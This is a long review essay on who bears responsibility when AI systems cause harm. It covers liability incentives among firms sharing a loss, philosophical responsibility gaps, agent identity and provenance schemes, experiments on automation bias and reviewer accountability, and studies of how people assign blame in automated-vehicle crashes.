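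The ferry Herald of Free Enterprise capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, killing nearly 200 people. In *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, Lauwaert and Oimann describe a crew member who went to sleep and left the doors open, another person who didn't check them, and designers who failed to fit necessary lights. Lauwaert and Oimann think several people were morally responsible, and that the difficulty is knowing who was responsible for what, and to what extent. Even if investigators had worked out every share exactly, each person might still have expected too small a share of the consequences to make another check worth the trouble.

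Some arithmetic shows how this can happen. Suppose a model developer, a company that builds an agent on the model, and a deployer all know about a fault that will cause a loss of $100,000. Any one of them could prevent the loss by spending $40,000. Somebody clearly should, because it would save $60,000 overall. Whether anybody does depends on who will have to pay for the loss:

| Who pays for the loss | Cost to each paying firm if it happens | Does anyone prevent it? |
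|---|---|---|
| None of the firms, because nobody can identify them | – | No |
| All three, equally | $33,333 | No |
| One firm that can prevent it | $100,000 | Yes |
| One firm that cannot prevent it | $100,000 | No |

In the second case, everyone knows which firms were involved, all of them pay, and the victims are fully compensated. The loss still happens because no firm will spend $40,000 to avoid paying $33,333. In the deterrence formula, bearing a third of the loss has the same effect on a firm as a one-in-three chance of paying all of it. A firm must expect to bear more than 40% of this loss before prevention saves it money.

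Having fewer firms helps less than one might expect. If only two firms split the loss, each faces $50,000, so each would rather spend $40,000 to prevent it than let it happen, but would much rather the other firm spent the money. If they can't coordinate and they behave alike, the only stable outcome is for each to spend it one time in five, and then the loss happens 64% of the time.

The three firms could agree to share the cost of prevention. If each contributed $13,333, each would save $20,000. Firms that already have contracts with one another might well do this, and splitting the loss would then do little damage. But they have to discover the fault in time, know who the others are, and trust one another to pay. A deployer that downloads a free model may never have spoken to its developer, and the developer may not even know the deployer exists.

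Cooper and colleagues recommend strict liability for whoever is best placed to prevent the harm, which corresponds to the third case. A court or legislature must then identify that party. A moderate mistake wastes money but still prevents the loss. For example, if the deployer is made liable and has to spend $90,000 to do what the developer could do for $40,000, the extra cost is $50,000. Choosing a firm that can't prevent the loss achieves nothing unless that firm can pay another to do it. Choosing a judgment-proof firm with less than $40,000 to lose doesn't help either.

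### Is there sometimes nobody to hold responsible?

Some philosophers think AI creates a worse problem, a "responsibility gap", in which nobody is responsible. Lauwaert and Oimann contrast this with stepping in chewing gum on the pavement, where somebody is to blame for dropping it, though you will probably never find out who.

Matthias (2004) argues in *The responsibility gap* that people can be responsible for a machine only if they control it. Someone who burns down their house while using a candle normally is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, its manufacturer is responsible. Matthias thinks that when a machine keeps learning after it is sold, sometimes neither the user nor the manufacturer has enough control to be responsible. In one example, an elevator that adapts to the traffic in an office building leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and the executive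 misses an important meeting. The manufacturer can reply that the elevator had changed its own parameters since leaving the factory and that nobody could have predicted this. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot bridge.

This argument seems to prove less than Matthias wants. He himself points out that a system which learns by trial and error is bound to make errors. The manufacturer can therefore foresee this kind of error, even if it can't foresee this particular one, and by the standard Thompson applies to executives, that is enough to make it responsible. It could have programmed the elevator never to leave anyone waiting for more than five minutes, whatever the elevator had learned. Even if nobody is to blame for what the elevator did at that moment, accountability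 needs to influence someone's decision to sell it without such a limit.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, think that Matthias described only one gap of four:

- **Culpability.** People who contribute to an avoidable car crash may all have good excuses, because none of them could individually have predicted or prevented it.
- **Moral accountability.** A doctor who relies on an AI diagnosis may be unable to explain it to the patient.
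- **Public accountability.** Citizens may get no explanation of a government decision, because programmers and private contractors now make choices that officials used to make.
- **Active responsibility.** People who should prevent harm may not know that this is their job, or may lack the ability or motivation to do it.

The gap in active responsibility is closest to the problem of the three firms, though it is broader. The firms know about the fault and can fix it, but lack the motivation. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also describe a manager who sincerely believes that a product's effects on privacy are somebody else's concern, and soldiers who know the law on using an AI weapon but have too little training or can't resist pressure from their superiors. A larger fine might motivate the manager to check, but it would do much less for soldiers who lack the training to use the weapon lawfully.

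Other philosophers think worries about such gaps are overstated. Lauwaert and Oimann argue that AI does not necessarily create a responsibility gap, and that a gap would not necessarily be a problem. They add that developers of unpredictable systems have a greater duty to think about what could go wrong. Simpson and Müller, whose argument Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, compare AI to bridges. Bridges sometimes collapse without anyone being culpable, and society accepts this if everybody took reasonable precautions. Simpson and Müller would accept such cases with AI too, provided it reduces both the total risk and the risk to each person, and failures are as rare as technologically feasible.

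Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some gaps in culpability are acceptable, but they reply that this merely restates the problem, because engineers broadly know what reasonable care means for a bridge, while people still disagree about what it means for AI. The comparison with bridges also gives little reassurance about prevention, because it concerns when society should forgive an accident and assumes that somebody has already taken the precautions.

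Strict liability doesn't depend on blame, so it can also deter harm when no one can be blamed. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn against relying on legal changes alone, which may not change the habits of engineers and managers. That worry is reasonable for firms that treat damages as a routine expense and never tell their engineers what caused the harm.

### Naming an overseer in advance

Thompson later proposed making specific people responsible for preventing the next disaster, as well as looking for those who caused the last one. Investigators first separate individual errors from defects in the organisation's structure. The organisation then appoints people to monitor that structure and to change it, or recommend changes, when it could lead to a serious failure. If they neglect this duty, it is clear who is to blame, even if many people contributed to the disaster.

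These overseers have to be independent and knowledgeable, which is difficult because insiders usually know the most. Before the 2010 Deepwater Horizon explosion, which killed 11 workers and caused an oil spill, one US agency was responsible for both encouraging offshore drilling and making it safe. The government later split the agency into three. Thompson approves of the split, but he favours adding a citizens' council because the experts still mostly come from the same circles as the people they regulate. He admits the irony of adding hands to solve a problem of many hands, but the new ones would have no duty except oversight. Placing these bodies side by side, with none above the others, also avoids needing an overseer for every overseer.

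The commission that investigated the attacks of September 11, 2001 deliberately avoided blaming individuals because, one of its chairs later explained, newspapers would have written about nothing else. Thompson complains that its report used the passive voice when it described failures to share information. Reformers could not tell from those passages whose job needed to change. The commission did recommend a National Intelligence Director with personal responsibility for coordination, but the new director never received enough authority over budgets and staff to do the job.

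The same would be true of the three firms. An overseer with the power to order one of them to spend the $40,000 would prevent the loss, but one who could only recommend it would not change any firm's calculation.

Safety engineers have developed a more detailed way of assigning responsibility in advance. In *Evidencing responsibility for use of AI in safety critical systems*, Ryan, Porter and colleagues draw diagrams that connect people, companies and AI systems to the decisions, actions and omissions for which they are responsible. In these diagrams, an AI system can cause something but can't be answerable for it. Engineers can use the diagrams to look for safety tasks that nobody owns or that two parties each own, and assign them to whoever is best suited. The diagrams then become evidence in the safety case, which can show before deployment who has to reduce each risk. After an accident,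 lawyers can use the safety case to establish who failed to do so.

Thompson adds a separate body to watch the organisation, while Ryan and colleagues mainly distribute tasks among the parties already involved. Thompson also wants investigators to pursue individual responsibility as far as they can. Ryan and colleagues prefer to ask people to justify their conduct without presuming they deserve blame, because safety engineering relies on staff who aren't afraid to report problems. Thompson's overseers would rely on such reports too, so it would be unwise to make staff afraid to report problems.

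The diagrams have limits. Ryan and colleagues accept that nobody can document every decision that might affect safety. They also consider only systems built for a particular purpose, not general models such as ChatGPT. A diagram alone doesn't give people a motive to carry out the tasks they accepted. That requires an assessor who can refuse approval, or a court that will later hold them to those tasks.

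### Identities and provenance records for AI agents

AI agents make both problems harder. In an interview for *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026), Jordi Weinstock of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center describes an agent that splits a task among thousands of subagents. By the time they finish, no human can easily reconstruct which subagent did what.

Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain propose sorting AI systems by how risky they are and whether someone is accountable for them, on the model of medieval English law about animals. New York City's MyCity chatbot, which wrongly told business owners that they could take a cut of their workers' tips, is like a harmless dog. Nobody at City Hall wrote that advice, but the city owns the chatbot and has to fix it. A dangerous system with no accountable owner is like a wolf, which medieval communities eliminated. The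 comparison is useful in suggesting that regulators should act differently when nobody can be held accountable, but it is less helpful when a system has three owners.

One way to avoid having agents with no identifiable owner is to connect every agent to a legal person. He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*, describe a national identity system that they helped build in China, with a public launch planned for the third quarter of 2026. An agent presents a credential whenever it calls a service that requires one, and the service keeps a record connecting the action to the agent. The Ministry of Public Security holds the owner's identity and the State Information Center holds the list of their agents, so neither can connect an agent to its owner alone. Companies don't learn the owner's name or how to find it. A legal authority can identify the owner by compelling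 both bodies to disclose what they hold, but no technical barrier stops a state from doing this improperly.

He and colleagues argue that such a system is necessary because no preventive system catches everything, so some harms will always have to be attributed afterwards. This is surely true of AI agents in general, but not necessarily of every particular harm. For example, the verified layer that Moon and Varshney built leaves no forbidden action to attribute, as long as its assumptions hold. He and colleagues also ask which kind of accountability is sufficient for a legal remedy, and attribution can be sufficient for that without preventing any harm.

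Their system only partly solves the identification problem. Registration is voluntary under current law. Harm that an agent does outside the recorded calls leaves only conventional evidence. When subagents share their parent's key, the records identify the right owner but not which subagent acted. Worse, a criminal could pay someone to pass the identity check once and then register any number of agents in that person's name. The records would then lead to someone who didn't control the agents and may have no money.

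Still, the system has one advantage over splitting the loss, because it usually identifies a single owner. If that owner is a company that could have prevented the harm, making it pay in full gives it a good reason to prevent such harms. But the agents run on their owners' computers, phones or cloud accounts, and someone who runs an agent on a phone can't fix a flaw in the underlying model. They could prevent some harms by restricting what the agent may do or by no longer using it, but the developer, who could fix the flaw for everyone, may pay nothing.

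Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, take on the harder task of measuring how much each party contributed. They want agents to produce provenance records, which connect each step to the components behind it and to the people who built or maintain them. A party's causal contribution, κ, is then

κ = P(harm, given what happened) − P(harm, had that party's decisions been removed or neutralised)

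Parties that should have foreseen the harm share responsibility in proportion to κ, and those that couldn't have foreseen it bear none. A party's κ is the amount by which its mistake raised the chance of harm. The shares add up to one, with any remainder going to institutions, such as certifiers, that could have closed the gap. Suppose the chance of harm was 90%, and would have been 30% without a toolmaker's mistake or 60% without a deployer's. Then κ is 0.6 for the toolmaker and 0.3 for the deployer. If both should have foreseen the harm and there is no remainder, the toolmaker bears two thirds of the responsibility and the deployer one third.

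Under this formula, each of the three firms has a contribution of 1 and a share of one third, because any one of them could have reduced the chance of the loss from 100% to zero. If they pay according to these shares, each faces $33,333 and none of them acts, so the loss would still happen even if the records were perfect. The formula also omits what prevention would have cost each party, which a court would need to know to put the loss on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply.

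Measuring responsibility by what would change if one contributor were removed can also excuse everyone directly involved. Suppose that two plug-ins from different companies each send the same confidential file to an outsider. Removing either one alone would not have prevented the leak, so both have a contribution of zero and all the responsibility goes to institutions. This repeats the old excuse that somebody else would have done it. Thompson's version of causation would avoid this result, since each plug-in would have been necessary in the other's absence.

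Hu and colleagues recognize that attribution isn't enough. They expect firms in open markets to spend nothing on testing how different companies' tools behave together unless regulators require it, because such testing benefits everyone but costs the tester money. They also want provenance records to help people stop an agent before it does irreversible harm. In preliminary experiments on four benchmarks, they trained monitors to predict from an agent's first steps whether it would fail, and the monitors did much better than chance. For example, when a web-browsing agent entered a badly aimed search query, typically about a quarter of the way through the task, the monitor estimated the risk of failure at 51%.

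Predicting a failure is different from measuring who contributed to it. Hu and colleagues hold the developer of the agent's search skill responsible for the bad search, and the platform operator responsible for a detour to an outside search engine, but these are judgements about who had a duty to prevent each mistake. The monitors may be more useful for prevention than for dividing blame. Someone would still have to pay for them and have the authority to interrupt the agent, and if all three firms share that job, each has a reason to leave it to the others.

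## Experiments on whether accountable people catch more machine errors

To avoid dividing responsibility among many people, an organization can make one person check what an AI system does and answer for any errors that get through. If deterrence works, this person will check carefully because they expect consequences for missing an error. Psychologists began testing this idea on users of automated systems in the 1990s. They found that accountability can make people catch more errors but often has no effect.

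### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of checking other available evidence. It leads to omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the aid did not flag it, and commission errors, in which a person follows a wrong instruction from the aid without checking it or despite evidence against it.

In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka measured both kinds of error in 80 students who performed a simplified flying task. The students used a joystick to follow a moving target. They also watched gauges and a map, and had to press the correct button whenever a gauge went into the red or the plane passed a marker. Half of them had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions for another six. Skitka told the students that the aid could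 make mistakes but that the other instruments were always right.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, while students without an aid missed an average of 0.18. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. Only one of them resisted all six, and nearly a quarter followed every one.

They did this even though they underestimated how reliable the aid was. On average, they guessed that it announced about 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%. So a reviewer who is sceptical of an AI system in general may still accept a particular wrong answer from it.

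Students who used the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with about 84 for those who didn't use it. An employer would therefore have good reason to keep such an aid and look for another way to reduce the errors it causes.

People seem to treat AI much the same way. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites evidence of automation bias in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, and notes that the bias's size and persistence appear to vary with the task, the interface and accountability.

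### Students, pilots and recruiters

Burdick, Skitka and colleagues reported in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (1996) that people who saw themselves as accountable for their accuracy or performance were significantly less likely to show automation bias in a simulated cockpit.

In an experiment published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick varied what students had to account for. Students who were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation errors. Accountability for speed or for tracking a target did not help. This makes sense if people focus on what they expect to be asked about. A company that judges its reviewers by how many AI decisions they process in an hour holds them accountable without giving them a reason to catch more errors.

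Professional pilots reacted differently from the students. They flew simulator scenarios that gave them opportunities to make omission and commission errors, and the experimenters imposed accountability on some of them. This had no significant effect on how well the pilots performed. However, pilots who reported feeling accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation double-checked it more often and made fewer errors.

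The second finding is only a correlation, because nobody assigned the feeling of accountability to pilots at random. It therefore does not show that airlines should make their pilots feel accountable. Conscientious pilots may feel more accountable and also check more, in which case making a careless pilot feel accountable might change nothing. The causation could also run the other way, since a pilot who has just checked everything may be more willing to say they feel accountable. The researchers found the pattern in an analysis they carried out after the fact, which makes a chance result more likely. The pilots' accounts of their own behaviour were not fully reliable either, because when they described their decisions, they tended to remember cues that they had expected but that had not been there.

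The finding that imposed accountability had no effect is also hard to interpret. Professional pilots already answer to an airline and a regulator, and would be on board in a real crash, so a researcher's instructions may add very little. If so, the experiment shows only that extra accountability does little for people who already have plenty, and their existing accountability could still have a large effect.

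Students don't have this background, and they continued to respond well to accountability. Shah and Bliss (2017), in *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, had 52 students identify targets in a simulated combat task with help from an aid. The aid was right 60% of the time for some students and 80% for others. Students with the worse aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among those who were held accountable. This is encouraging, because people with a bad aid have the most to gain from checking it. But the experiment was small, with only 13 people for each combination of accountability and reliability if the groups were of equal size.

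The result was less encouraging for choosing job applicants. In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) asked people to make a first selection using an AI dashboard that recommended candidates. One group received only general information about the system, another was told that it could make errors, and a third was told that they were responsible for the decision. The group told about errors checked the recommendations more thoroughly, but the group told about their responsibility did not, which surprised the researchers. Participants who checked more also tended to choose more suitable applicants, although this is another correlation.

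A reminder of responsibility may be too weak. In Bovens's sense, accountability requires a forum that can ask questions, and a person can be told that a decision is theirs without expecting anyone to ask about it. A warning about errors also tells people that there may be errors to find. It is not a complete remedy, however, since Skitka's students knew that their aid made mistakes and still followed most of its wrong instructions.

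### When accountability improves judgement

The mixed results are typical of research on accountability in general. In *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed experiments on many kinds of judgement and asked when accountability improves judgement, when it has no effect and when it makes biases worse. Tetlock later summed up the answer in an interview with Government Executive (2017): "Most forms of accountability do not have beneficial effects on judgment and choice."

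The word "accountability" covers several psychological mechanisms. *Reimagining accountability in K–12 education* (Gill, Lerner and Meosky, 2016) takes four of them from the review. People may feel accountable because somebody is watching, others can identify what they did, they expect to give reasons, or they expect consequences that depend on an assessment of their performance. An audit trail that names each reviewer mostly makes their work identifiable. It leads reviewers to expect to give reasons only if somebody is going to read it and ask them to explain.

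Accountability is most likely to make people think more carefully and self-critically under these conditions:

- They know that they will have to explain themselves before they make up their minds.
- They do not know what the audience wants to hear.
- They respect the audience and regard its questions as legitimate.
- They are under no pressure to defend something they have already said or done.

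The second condition matters because people who know their audience's opinion can just adopt it, which is easier than thinking the question through. If they don't know it, the safest thing to do is to imagine what a critic might object to, and this reveals real weaknesses. The first and last conditions matter because people who have already committed themselves to a decision tend to use their intelligence to defend it instead of reconsidering it.

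*Do the Right Thing*, a study of managers, found that accountability can lead them to emphasise information that the people they answer to will accept, even when other information is more accurate. In an advertising agency, for example, research staff are likely to favour numbers because their supervisors do, while creative staff favour empathy and personal judgement, and each group can justify its choice to its own supervisors.

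Human review of AI often violates these conditions. For example, a clerk might review an AI agent's changes to customer records. If the clerk's manager introduced the agent and wants it to save money, the clerk knows which answer the manager would like. If an investigator arrives after something has gone wrong, the clerk has already approved the change and now has to defend it. A company could do better by telling the clerk in advance that someone outside the manager's department will pick some decisions at random, both approvals and refusals, and ask for the reasons. This would satisfy most of the conditions, but it would take up time the company had hoped to save.

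In *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*, 40 people worked with an AI agent on a resource-management task, and half of them expected to have to justify their strategy. That half took more time and shared more resources with the agent. Sharing can help or hurt the result, depending on what the agent does with the resources, so the study is evidence that accountability changes how people work with AI, but not that it helps them notice its mistakes.

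### Judging the decision or the result

People can be accountable for how they made a decision (process accountability) or for how it turned out (outcome accountability). Under process accountability, a reviewer might have to show that they compared an AI's recommendation with the original documents. Under outcome accountability, only the number of bad recommendations they let through would matter.

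Psychologists have usually preferred process accountability to outcome accountability. A good decision can turn out badly through bad luck, and people who worry about results may become too anxious to think well or may keep going with a failing plan because they have already invested in it. According to Gill and colleagues' summary, behavioural research finds few benefits from outcome accountability.

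Most of this research used single laboratory sessions and tasks where good methods led fairly reliably to good results. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, ran a much longer experiment. For ten months, 1,850 people forecast political events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date. The researchers randomly assigned them to process accountability, outcome accountability or an equal mix of the two. Everyone in these groups received the same training.

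The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the forecast probabilities and what happened. It runs from 0, which is perfect, to 2. A forecaster who gives 75% to an event that happens, and therefore 25% to its not happening, scores 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.125. These were the scores when the researchers averaged the forecasts within each group:

| Accountable for | Brier score | Constant probability on the right answer that would give this score |
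|---|---|---|
| Process | 0.330 | 59% |
| Both | 0.297 | 61% |
| Outcome | 0.277 | 63% |

The last column assumes questions with two possible answers. The differences are modest, but they go against the usual advice. Outcome accountability's advantage grew over time, so it might easily not have shown up in a single session. Chang and colleagues think people who answer only for results are freer to experiment and find out what works. But forecasters under process accountability, who had to explain their thinking, wrote explanations that helped other people make better forecasts.

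The experiment may have used a poor version of process accountability. Half of the process score came from things like how often people updated their forecasts and how many links they included, and the other half came from ratings of their written reasoning. These measures correlated with accuracy in earlier years, but adding links to get a higher score doesn't make someone a better forecaster. Chang and colleagues admit that any such comparison is open to the objection that it tested an unfairly weak version of one side.

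They also report that a group with no accountability did much worse, scoring 0.411 against 0.282 for a group accountable for outcomes. This is weaker evidence than it looks because, by the paper's own account, the people in the two groups were not well matched. The unaccountable group also received no training or feedback. Training probably doesn't explain the gap, since outcome-accountable forecasters did about equally well with and without it. But feedback might, because people who never find out whether they were right have little chance to improve, even if they are held accountable.

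Lack of feedback is a serious problem for outcome accountability in the supervision of AI. Forecasters learned how a question had turned out about three times a month, but a reviewer who mistakenly approves the deletion of an inactive customer's records may never find out, and neither may the employer. Where errors stay hidden, a company can only judge the process. It could measure some outcomes by planting errors, much as Skitka did, and counting how many each reviewer catches. Reviewers would then get feedback, at least on the kinds of error the company thought to plant.

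Outcome accountability evidently changed behaviour in American schools, but not always as legislators intended. Gill and colleagues describe how schools that faced penalties for poor test results spent more time preparing for tests and less on untested subjects, and how some educators cheated. Many teachers also distrusted the statistical models that estimated their contribution to pupils' progress, and distrust can undermine accountability even if the models are fair. Still, most field studies of high-stakes testing found benefits in at least some schools, grades or subjects.

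### The cost of checking

Recent experiments with AI have paid more attention to effort. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, begin with a simple model of a person who can either accept an AI's answer or work out their own. Let P(AI) be the probability that the AI is right and P(H) the probability that the person is right when working alone. The person gains γ for a correct answer, loses β for a wrong one, and spends effort worth λ on working it out. A rational person then accepts the AI's answer if

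P(AI) ≥ P(H) − λ / (γ + β)

The last term means that people will sometimes accept the AI's answer even though they know their own would probably be better, because the improvement isn't worth the effort. Accountability can help by increasing β, the penalty for being wrong, which makes the last term smaller.

Suppose a reviewer who checks is right 90% of the time, the AI is right 80% of the time, and checking takes effort worth $2. If every error cost the reviewer $100, checking would save $10 on average and be worth the effort. If only one error in ten were discovered, checking would save $1, and the reviewer would do better to accept whatever the AI proposed. A low chance of getting caught has the same effect on Shavell's firm.

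A better AI makes it harder to motivate the reviewer to check. Suppose the AI is right 98% of the time, the reviewer is right 99% of the time, and checking costs the reviewer $2. Even if every error is discovered, checking saves the reviewer only $1 on average, so the $100 penalty that used to make the reviewer careful no longer does. But if each error costs a customer $10,000, checking still saves the customer $100 on average. The employer could raise the penalty, but an employee can't pay $10,000 very often.

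Holstein and colleagues tested whether a bonus for independent work would help. They recruited 180 people online to identify up to 30 distorted pictures in five minutes. An AI suggested an answer to each one and showed how confident it was. The first group earned 6 pence for each correct answer. The second earned 3 pence, plus 3 pence if they had chosen to solve the picture themselves. The third earned 3 pence, plus 6 pence if they had solved the picture themselves and the AI had low confidence.

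The bonuses reduced reliance on the AI. The first group accepted its suggestion without trying to solve the picture about 51% of the time, compared with 13% in the second group and 20% in the third. Accuracy hardly changed, at 64.3% in the first group, 63.2% in the second and 65.3% in the third.

The paper reports the third group's gain of one percentage point as highly significant, but this is hard to believe because the difference is only 0.09 standard deviations. An ordinary test on two groups of 60 people would not come close to distinguishing it from chance. The third group did somewhat better than the first on pictures where people usually beat the AI (57.3% correct, compared with 49.9%). One would expect a well-aimed bonus to help on these pictures, so the experiment is worth repeating with more people.

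Many participants earned the bonus more easily by choosing to solve a picture themselves and then giving the answer the AI had just suggested. This happened 45% of the time in the second group, compared with 17% in the first. Some of these cases must have been honest agreement, but several participants said they did it for the money. Employers who reward signs of independent checking could see the same behavior. For example, if an audit trail records that a reviewer opened a file before approving it, reviewers could learn to open files without checking them.

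Bonuses for accuracy had no consistent effect in a larger experiment either. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 online workers to check ten figures each for carbon dioxide emissions that an AI had supposedly taken from tables in company reports, and offered some of them a bonus for good performance. Workers who had to supply the right figure whenever they marked one as wrong accepted more of the wrong figures.

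That second result fits the model well. Having to supply a correction makes disagreeing with the AI more work than agreeing with it. Many accountability rules could have this effect by accident. A bank that requires staff to write a justification whenever they overrule an AI's loan recommendation makes them accountable for overruling it, but also discourages them from doing so. Asking for reasons on a random sample of all decisions would avoid this.

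The strongest predictor of performance was people's attitude to AI, which Beck and colleagues had measured in a survey a week earlier. People who were sceptical of AI found more errors. This doesn't prove that making people more sceptical would help, because the researchers did not assign attitudes at random. But a company may catch more errors by choosing sceptical reviewers than by paying reviewers a bonus.

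### From short tasks to professional work

With random assignment, even a short experiment with students can show that accountability changed behaviour, but the size of the change at work is much harder to predict. The people in Holstein and colleagues' experiment could earn at most £1.80 in rewards and bonuses, and nobody's career depended on the result. Real consequences could make professionals far more careful. But professionals also have to stay alert for years, often with a system that is nearly always right, which is harder than it is for a student to stay alert for an hour because someone is watching.

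The AI in these recent experiments was also modest by current standards. Holstein and colleagues used an older kind of image-recognition network, and Beck and colleagues used a simulated AI whose suggestions they controlled. An error by a good language model may be rarer and more plausible than a wrong label on a blurred photograph, and checking it may take an hour instead of ten seconds. Under the model, these differences would make accountability less effective unless the penalties or the chances of detection also increased.

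Expertise does not seem to be enough protection either. Wrong AI recommendations make radiologists at every level of experience less accurate at reading mammograms.

The best test of whether accountability carries over from experiments to workplaces is a study of employee ratings, not of work with machines. *A Field Experiment Testing Whether Accountability Reduces Racial Gaps in Performance Evaluations* (2026) covered 3,266 managers at one company who rated 17,149 employees. It found no evidence that an accountability message narrowed the gap between the ratings of white and minority employees. The sample was large, and the managers did not seem to have ignored the message. Yet similar wording did change people's decisions in an online experiment the researchers ran alongside it.

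Lerner and Tetlock's conditions offer one possible explanation. People in an online experiment meet an imaginary employee for the first time, so they learn they are accountable before they have an opinion. Managers have usually known their staff for months and already made up their minds. Someone who has approved an AI agent's work for half a year is in much the same position.

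## Experiments on who is blamed when people and machines fail together

When a person and a machine both contribute to an accident, a jury or an employer has to decide who or what is to blame, and other people learn what to expect from how they usually decide. Researchers study these decisions by giving participants vignettes, which are short written stories about an accident, with details varied at random, and asking who was at fault.

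### Taking over from a machine

*Fumble! Anti-Human Bias in the Wake of Socio-Technical System Failures*, by Joseph Avery, describes a car that drives itself until it meets something it can't handle and tells the human driver to take over. Thirty Americans eligible for jury service each read 16 reports of crashes that followed such a handoff. The reports varied in how much recent practice the driver had, how difficult the situation was and how long the driver had been in control. Participants rated who was at fault on a scale from 0 (definitely the human driver) to 100 (definitely the AI). The average rating was 12.5, and no report averaged more than 28.

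Blaming the driver seems fair in the reports where the driver had been in control for half an hour or more. But participants also put most of the fault on the driver when the car gave up control in a torrential rainstorm and crashed moments later, which seems less fair. Avery had told participants that the AI had proved reliable in tests and on real roads, which may have made the driver look worse.

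Giving participants a company to blame made little difference. Two more groups of 30 read the same reports, but the far end of their scale was the AI's developers or the company that created it. Their average ratings were 12.5 and 15.4. Another 35 people gave much the same answers whether they were asked about fault, legal liability or proximate cause, the legal term for a cause closely enough connected to a harm to make someone liable for it.

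People might blame whoever acted last. To test this, Avery wrote a story in which an expert adviser recommends bail of $40,000 for a 26-year-old Black man charged with assault and battery, when $5,000 would arguably have been more standard. The judge has to review the case independently but sets bail at $40,000. The man can't pay and spends a long time in jail before the case is dismissed, and auditors later conclude that the decision may have resulted from racial bias. Half of the 130 participants read that the adviser was an AI, and half read that it was a human.

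On a scale from 0 (definitely the judge) to 100 (definitely the adviser), the average was 37.6 when the adviser was an AI and 46.8 when it was human, which is statistically indistinguishable from an even split. So people don't always blame the last person to act, though they did blame the judge more when the adviser was a machine. The difference was only nine points, and the judge was blamed much less than the driver in the car experiment, perhaps because the AI adviser plainly made a mistake, while the car had detected that it needed help and was no longer driving when it crashed.

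Avery thinks people blame the human because they see only the human as capable of acting morally. Participants did rate the AI's moral capacity far lower than the judge's (18 against 63 out of 100), and they tended to put more fault on whoever they rated higher. But this correlation was weak. Its reported significance level implies that the moral capacity ratings accounted for only about 2% of the variation in fault.

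Madeleine Clare Elish had already coined the term "moral crumple zones" for human operators who take the blame for failures they had little control over. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash. Elish argues that blaming the operator protects the technology's reputation. Avery replies that ordinary participants had no reason to protect a bail algorithm.

Learning that people perform badly when they take over from a machine can change these judgements. In a last experiment with 80 people, Avery told half of them about research showing this, which moved the average in the bail story from 38.3 to 49.4, almost an even split. The answers also became more spread out, and Avery suggests that some participants may have blamed the judge more after learning that people in this position often fail. Participants read a blunt statement that handoffs set people up to fail,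 which an opposing expert would probably dispute in a real trial.

### Drivers who share control, and machines that drive alone

Avery's participants may not have realised how hard it is to take over suddenly. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022) tested whether people who do realise this blame the driver less. They gave each of 250 licensed drivers one of five stories about a driver called Robyn. In every story, Robyn's car has been driving itself for a long time when it suddenly signals Robyn to take over. Robyn fails to, and the car crashes. In one story Robyn has been paying full attention. In the others Robyn has been looking for a podcast, reading the news, wondering what to have for dinner or daydreaming about a holiday.

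Participants understood that a distracted Robyn was less aware of the road and less able to prevent the crash, but they still held Robyn mainly responsible. In the researchers' statistical model, responsibility on a 100-point scale was 65 points lower for the car than for Robyn, and 56 points lower for the manufacturer. Participants' views of Robyn's ability to take control had no detectable effect on how much they blamed Robyn.

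This isn't necessarily a mistake. A drunk driver is also less able to avoid a crash, and people don't generally treat that as an excuse. Many participants reasoned this way, pointing out that Robyn chose to use the car and was supposed to supervise it. That argument is much stronger against a driver who was reading the news than against one whose mind wandered during a long, monotonous task, yet participants blamed the two about equally. Beckers and colleagues point out that even highly trained pilots struggle to supervise an autopilot for long periods.

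An experiment from the previous year seems to show the opposite. In *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021) had 198 people read six stories in which a driver makes a mistake and crashes. The driver was human for some participants and a machine for others. People blamed the machine slightly more for the same mistakes, and a second experiment with 317 people had the same overall result. High expectations of machines don't seem to explain this, because participants in the second experiment thought the machine was more likely to make a mistake. Franklin and colleagues suggest that people may hold machines to a higher standard even when they think machines drive worse.

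The obvious difference is that each of these cars had only one driver. When the machine drove, there was no human who could have intervened. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018), in *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, had compared both arrangements in the same set of experiments. In their stories, a car kills a pedestrian. Sometimes the main driver is doing fine until the standby driver wrongly takes over. Participants then blamed the standby driver, and it made no significant difference whether that was a human or a machine. In other stories the main driver makes a mistake and the standby driver fails to correct it. These were the average ratings of blame and causal responsibility in the second experiment, out of 100:

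| Who was in control | Human | Machine and its maker |
|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | – | 76 |
| Machine driving, human on standby | 70 | 60 |
| Human driving, machine on standby | 73 | 49 |

The table's figures for humans are derived from the paper's regression. Participants blamed the machine less when a human shared control, even though they rated each party separately and could have blamed the human without lowering the machine's rating. They rated humans and machines as equally competent, so the drop wasn't due to thinking the machine less capable. The effect may not hold everywhere, because machines and humans got similar blame ratings in a third experiment, where the car had to hit either one pedestrian or five.

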